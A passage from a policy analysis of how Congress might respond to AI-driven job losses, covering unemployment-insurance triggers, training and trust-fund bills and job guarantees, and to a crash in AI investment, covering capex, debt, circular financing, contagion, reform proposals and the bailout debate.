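The table applies the thresholds to past unemployment to give a rough idea of how quickly they would be met. It uses the official national rates as they now stand and counts the months from the start of the recession to the first month whose figures crossed the threshold. The government usually publishes those figures the following month. Wyden's thresholds use three-month averages, while Anthropic's use a single month's rate. The calculation excludes states that would have qualified earlier on their own figures.

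| Threshold | From December 2007 | From February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill: rise of half a point | 2 months (February 2008) | 2 months (April) |
| 2025 bill: 5.5% | 7 months (July 2008) | 2 months (April) |
| 2025 bill: 8.5% | 16 months (April 2009) | 3 months (May) |
| Anthropic's Tier 2: 10% | 22 months (October 2009) | 2 months (April) |

In 2008 the half-point trigger would have started extra weeks of unemployment benefits about three months before Congress's emergency extension, but unemployment did not reach 10 per cent until four months after the recession had ended. Anthropic says "about" 10 per cent, but unemployment did not reach even 9.5 per cent until June 2009. Anthropic's tiers are a guide for policymakers and would not switch anything on automatically. The 2008 timing is therefore a reason to pass the Tier 2 reforms well before unemployment reaches 10 per cent, because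 an automatic UI trigger adopted at that point would come too late to serve most of its purpose.

In 2020 every threshold would have been met too late, because the April figures came out weeks after the CARES Act became law. A tier can also quickly become useless as a guide. April's rate of 14.8 per cent was well above the previous post-war peak of 10.8 per cent in 1982, so the country would have jumped from Tier 1 to Tier 3 in a month. It would have reached only Tier 2 if the earlier peak included the Great Depression, when unemployment reached roughly 25 per cent. Anthropic does not say which peak it means. It says temporary and lasting shocks need different responses, but the unemployment rate does not show which kind is happening.

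A slow loss of jobs causes a different problem, because the unemployment rate does not count people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 5,952 have jobs and 248 are unemployed, for an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent. AI then reduces the number of jobs by seven a month, equivalent to about 2.3 million a year across the United States. In one version, all seven people look for new work; in the other, two look and five stop looking, the split that Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in places exposed to Chinese imports.

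| Threshold | Everyone keeps looking | Most give up |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill: rise of half a point | 6 months | Not in the first eight years |
| 2025 bill: 5.5% | 15 months | 42 months |
| 2025 bill: 8.5% | 41 months | 117 months |
| Anthropic's Tier 2: 10% | 54 months | 149 months |

The town loses the same number of jobs either way. When most people give up looking for work, almost 5 per cent of the jobs have gone before the first extra weeks of benefits arrive, and more than 17 per cent before Tier 2. The half-point trigger never activates because it covers only a year, and unemployment never rises fast enough in that time.

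A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs would avoid this. If it fired when that share fell by one percentage point, it would fire in the fifteenth month in both versions. But the share also falls as a population ages and people retire. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would mostly solve that, though it would leave out the youngest workers, whose jobs AI seems to have affected first.

Anthropic tells governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no threshold for any of them. Wyden's jobseeker's allowance requires recipients to look for work, so it might indirectly keep some people in the unemployment figures who would otherwise have given up searching.

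### Data, training and a trust fund

Most of the earlier bills would do little for someone who had just lost a job. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the research organisation GovAI, identifies six bills about AI's effect on jobs that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026: the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act and the Workforce of the Future Act. According to the paper, their main aims are to collect better data and support training.

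All six have legal text, and Congress would probably agree on them more easily than on higher benefits. Better data could be very valuable because officials can see so little now. But GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or predict who will lose work. A reporting rule would depend largely on what employers chose to say, and some might hide AI's role if admitting it brought bad publicity or a tax.

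The training measures are mostly pilots, grants and tax credits for employers. GovAI questions whether they could grow fast enough if AI spread more quickly than past technologies. Pilots are a sensible way to find out what works, which the government needs to know before a shock. But a scheme that trains a few thousand people cannot suddenly take in a million, because it would need many more teachers and employers with vacancies. GovAI thinks a fuller response would include stronger unemployment insurance and programmes that can expand as job losses rise.

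Some newer proposals would have the AI industry pay. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announces a bill under which the companies that gain most from AI would have to invest in American workers. A federal trust fund would support workers, jobseekers and communities. If companies paid in for some years before any mass layoffs, the fund would have money ready, as Germany's employment agency did in 2020. Congress would have to borrow first and collect the tax later if it waited until the layoffs came.

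### General repair or aid for AI losses

Supporters of a stronger safety net disagree about whether the cause of a job loss should matter. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to the trade unions, wants better protection for people who lose a job "for any reason" (*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*). Robert Litan instead proposes transition insurance aimed specifically at AI disruption, and sets out its design and cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026). The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that unemployment insurance would not be enough if displacement were sweeping.

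This last argument is compatible with general repair. UI can pay people for their first year or so out of work, whatever the cause, and a separate programme can help those whose occupation has disappeared. Deciding who qualifies for the second programme is harder, as the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance shows.

Wyden's draft divides the money sensibly. Only the transition wages are reserved for people displaced by AI. Regular benefits, the extra weeks and the jobseeker's allowance do not depend on whether AI caused the job loss. If an official wrongly decided that AI had not caused a layoff, the worker would miss out on retraining support but would still have an income. Under a scheme that made all aid depend on AI being the cause, the same mistake would leave the worker with nothing extra.

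Opponents can fairly reply that most of the draft has little to do with AI. It would raise benefits permanently, even when jobs are plentiful, and the pandemic evidence that higher benefits barely reduced employment comes from a very unusual year. It also repeats reforms that Democrats wanted long before ChatGPT, though that may be why the text is so complete. It took a recession to get McDermott's 2007 bill into law, nearly two years later, and fear of AI might do the same for Wyden's. In an October poll that Blake cites, nearly 80 per cent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important, though they were not asked whether they would pay higher taxes for it.

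### Income or jobs

A deeper disagreement is over whether there will be enough work. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* reports that Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, even if most programmers lose theirs. It also reports that many academics and technologists think AI differs from earlier technologies and could push people out of paid work altogether.

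If Hatzius and Schmidt are right, governments should mainly help people move into the new jobs, perhaps with wage insurance or short training courses. But these policies could send people to compete for vacancies that do not exist if the forecast is wrong. Anthropic shares this concern and warns that some of its own early measures could do harm later by tying income more closely to employment. It would drop them if conditions moved towards Tier 3.

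Others would keep income tied to work and have the government provide the jobs. Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, with locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour, as reported in Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). The resolution states a position and would not by itself create any jobs. Anthropic's more limited version, in Tier 3, would spend some of the gains from AI on work such as caring and teaching, partly to fill existing shortages and partly so that people who want a job can have one.

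A guaranteed job would cost far more per person than a benefit. Full-time work at $25 an hour costs $52,000 a year in wages, before supervisors and equipment, while a year of Wyden's jobseeker's allowance costs $13,000. The public would get some useful work in return, and many people value a job for more than the pay. But a city cannot organise thousands of worthwhile jobs in a few weeks, so people would need an income while they waited.

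## A crash in AI investment

A crash in AI investment would first hurt companies and their lenders. Congress would therefore probably face requests first for money to steady the financial system, as in 2008, and only later for help for people who had lost their jobs. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from a Vanderbilt University research centre, proposes reforms for Congress to pass after such a crash. It opposes rescuing AI companies or their lenders and has no emergency plan for the first weeks.

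### Spending, borrowing and revenue

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, largely for AI. In 2021 the four spent about $125 billion.

For years they paid for this mostly out of their own earnings. In the third quarter their cash investment was more than double that of a year before, while their cash from operations had grown by only 10 per cent, according to a broker's report, *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (中金在线, 2026). Together they spent about $25 billion more than they took in, and only Microsoft generated enough cash to cover its investment.

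Borrowing has therefore grown quickly. The figures below come from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, summarised in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg 2026). The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 up to October | Over $680 billion ($130 billion in all of 2023) |
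| Share of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies | About 31% (under 6% in 2023) |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Leases that seven technology companies have signed but not started | Over $1 trillion |
| The same companies' purchase commitments and guarantees | Over $2 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest US banks to technology firms, data-centre developers and related borrowers | Close to $1 trillion |

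There is a good case that revenue justifies much of the spending. Google's cloud revenue rose by 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter, Microsoft's by 48 per cent and Amazon's by 39 per cent, according to 中财网's *北美云厂商资本开支暴增 AI基建链迎来强催化* (2026). 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) reports that customers have bought all the available capacity and placed orders into 2028. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

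However, those orders depend on the customers' ability to pay. OpenAI alone has agreed to deals worth more than $1 trillion, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, given to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, though it was growing fast. Ramzanali cites estimates that the industry will need between $650 billion and $2 trillion a year to justify its investment. Demand for computing is clearly real, but much of the order book depends on a few young companies growing extremely quickly for years. Growth that is slower than investors expected could be enough to cause a crash, even if AI does not fail.

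### How a crash could spread

If a large AI developer missed its revenue forecast and could not raise more money, its suppliers would suffer early, because many of them are also its investors. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, all own part of OpenAI and sell to it.

Ramzanali uses the term circular equity financing for deals in which a supplier buys shares in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. These deals can be risky for the supplier. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of shares, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer then loses half its value and stops buying, the chipmaker loses future sales and $5 billion of its assets at the same time. During the dot-com boom, the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco provided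 more than $10 billion of finance for their customers, but Ramzanali thinks that suppliers buying shares in customers on today's scale is new.

Chip companies also promise lenders that used chips will keep a minimum resale value, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊 2026). Such a promise costs nothing while demand is strong. But if a chipmaker has guaranteed a resale value of $400 million for a batch of chips that sells for only $100 million, it owes $300 million just as its own sales are falling.

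Much of the debt is hard to see. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows for one project, to fund Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Lenders rely on Meta's commitment to use the site, but the debt does not appear in Meta's accounts. The Federal Reserve's total of more than $3 trillion for leases, purchase commitments and guarantees is a maximum. It is not comparable with ordinary debt, because it includes many payments for computing that the companies will use. Still, in a crash, investors would struggle to work out who was about to lose money. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that this can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides".

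The losses would then reach lenders. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier data-centre debt. Private credit funds, which make loans in place of banks, get much of their money from pensions, retirement accounts and life insurance. For example, New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have money in a Blue Owl fund that lent to Meta's Louisiana project. Some borrowers are already fragile. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had $14 billion of debt and about $5 billion of revenue in 2025. It and similar companies have borrowed more than $20 billion against their chips, which lose value within a few years and would be hardest to sell in a crash.

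Companies would also stop building data centres. Ramzanali cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for more than 90 per cent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. The US imports many of the chips and servers, so its output would fall by less than that estimate implies, but construction workers and electricians would lose work quickly.

Finally, households would spend less as their shares and pensions shrank. Myers West told senators that a $1 trillion fall in share values could cut consumer spending by about $35 billion. She called this a significant shock, but it is only about a tenth of 1 per cent of US output. But a crash on the dot-com scale could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth, according to an estimate that Ramzanali cites. At the same ratio, spending would drop by $700 billion, or about 2 per cent of output. If banks had also lost enough to stop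 lending to healthy businesses, Congress would be facing a crisis close to that of 2008.

### Reforms written in advance

Ramzanali wrote before a crash because he expects Congress to "scramble" after one and shelve any reform that takes time to design. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which he thinks Congress wrote too quickly and which left the biggest banks larger than before. Dodd-Frank is a weak example of haste, because Congress passed it 22 months after the Lehman bankruptcy. The bank rescue of October 2008 would have been a better one.

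The paper covers eight areas. The last column shows how much legal text exists for each, based on the bills and laws that Ramzanali cites.

| Area | Main proposals | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Ban circular equity financing, make companies disclose data-centre debt, end state and local subsidies | None |
| Fraud | Prosecute offenders | Existing criminal law |
| Public cloud | Buy data centres from failed owners and run them for public use | Partial: a 2025 bill on computing for researchers |
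| Research | Pay for useful AI research that companies abandon | None |
| Workers | Expand unemployment insurance, end work requirements for other benefits, hire laid-off technology workers for public projects, limit surveillance at work | Partial: a 2023 bill on surveillance |
| Separation | Stop AI developers from owning data centres, cloud services or chip businesses | None for AI |
| Utility-style rules | Make chip, cloud and AI model companies treat customers equally, and create a digital regulator | Several bills on a regulator and on digital platforms |
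| Surveillance | Ban advertising, prices and wages based on personal data | Bills from 2023 and 2025 |

This is more detailed than the Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo, but Ramzanali himself calls it a "menu of options". The proposals that deal most directly with a crash have the least legal text. Drafters would still have to define a supplier, decide how large a stake it could hold in a customer, and say how long companies would have to sell. Most of the bills come from older arguments about privacy and competition. The 2023 bills have lapsed, and the 2025 bills will lapse when this Congress ends.

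Some of the reforms could also make a panic worse. Separation would force Alphabet to sell Google Cloud and Amazon to split off its cloud business, possibly when few buyers had money. A ban on circular financing would cut off one of the AI developers' main sources of cash. Ramzanali expects suppliers to pay out the profits they now invest in AI, and some shareholders to reinvest them more widely. Such reinvestment is plausible in normal times but unlikely during a crash. He accepts that Congress would do better to pass the reforms before a crash, when they might help prevent it.

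The public cloud is different because it depends on a crash to make data centres cheap. But their chips age fast, so if Congress took two years to approve the purchases, the government would be buying old machines.

### The argument over a rescue

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said she hoped the federal government might guarantee financing for chips and data centres. After a public backlash, OpenAI's leaders backed away from the remark, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not want the government to bail the company out if it failed. The White House also rejected the idea. The same month, analysts at J.P. Morgan added up what private investors could provide for AI infrastructure over five years, and labelled the $1.4 trillion shortfall as a need for "Alternative Capital/Government".

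The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that a bailout has already begun. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists government investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. Myers West, the institute's co-director, asked senators in June to investigate this support and stop it from growing.

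"Subsidies" is probably a better word for this help than "bailout." The institute itself defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and the AI industry was expanding rapidly when it received the help. The subsidies still move some of the risk to taxpayers, and the President could expand some of them during a crash without asking Congress.

Others expect a rescue on national-security grounds. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, told CNBC that the leading AI developers have such large liabilities that their only option is "to go to the government and say, nationalise us, please". Feeley (2026) agrees in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* and expects the government to end up responsible for data-centre debt as well.

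Congress accepted a similar argument in the CARES Act, which set aside $17 billion for companies critical to national security. A government might reasonably want to keep an AI developer's staff together and its models out of foreign hands. But it could do that without repaying investors, because a bankrupt company can keep operating while a court deals with its debts. The industry's political spending would probably help it press for more. Ramzanali wants the public to get something in return for any aid, such as shares in the company, and wants Congress to debate support for AI openly if the aim is national security.

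### What officials could do without a vote

| Measure | Could officials act at once? |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve loans to a broad group of solvent borrowers | Yes, with the Treasury Secretary's approval and good security |
| Federal loans for data centres and power plants | Yes, within existing programmes |
| Prosecuting fraud | Yes |
| Waiving work requirements for food aid and Medicaid | Partly: states can request waivers for areas with high unemployment |
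| Buying bank shares on the scale of 2008 | No: that authority expired in 2010 |
| Covering large losses on Federal Reserve loans | No: Congress would have to provide the money |
| Guaranteeing new debt across the banking industry | No: since 2010 this has needed Congress's approval |
| Buying failed data centres for a public cloud | No |
| Banning circular financing or splitting up companies | No |

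The Federal Reserve could help solvent insurers that were unable to sell their data-centre bonds, but section 13(3) does not let it rescue OpenAI alone. A July 2025 executive order encourages agencies to support data centres with loans, guarantees and grants, so the President could help the industry sooner than he could help its former workers. The waivers would suit those workers badly, because the waivers depend on unemployment in a particular area and Ramzanali expects an AI crash to hit particular occupations across the country.

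### How closely it would resemble 2008

A crash would resemble the crisis Congress faced in September 2008 in several ways that a gradual loss of jobs would not. Share prices would fall on a clear date, officials could ask Congress for a specific measure, and companies that wanted public money would have to accept conditions. The assets would also be hard to value, which was one reason the Treasury wanted such wide discretion in 2008.

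The financial system is stronger in some important ways, however. Banks' capital is close to record levels, household debt relative to the economy is below its historical median, and most homeowners could sell their homes for more than they owe. Shareholders would take many of the first losses, and the largest technology companies have other profitable businesses. Private credit funds can limit withdrawals, as Blue Owl had done by February 2026, which slows a panic but traps investors' money. But hedge funds are borrowing more heavily than at any time since records began in 2013, and they could be forced to sell assets.

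If a crash in AI investment did not cause a banking crisis, the dot-com crash would be a better guide than the 2008 financial crisis. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs, and the Nasdaq share index fell by about 80 per cent and took 15 years to recover. But Congress did not pass an emergency extension of unemployment benefits until March 2002, two years after the index peaked. Congress could again take a long time to help laid-off workers if it did not also have to rescue the financial system.

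Officials have had more warning this time than they had before the 2008 crisis. In the autumn of 2026 the Federal Reserve asked 23 people at banks, investment funds and similar firms about risks to the financial system, and 87 per cent named AI, up from 50 per cent in its May survey. In November the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said staff had begun modelling scenarios that include an AI disappointment. In the spring of 2008, Treasury officials thought the danger was receding.
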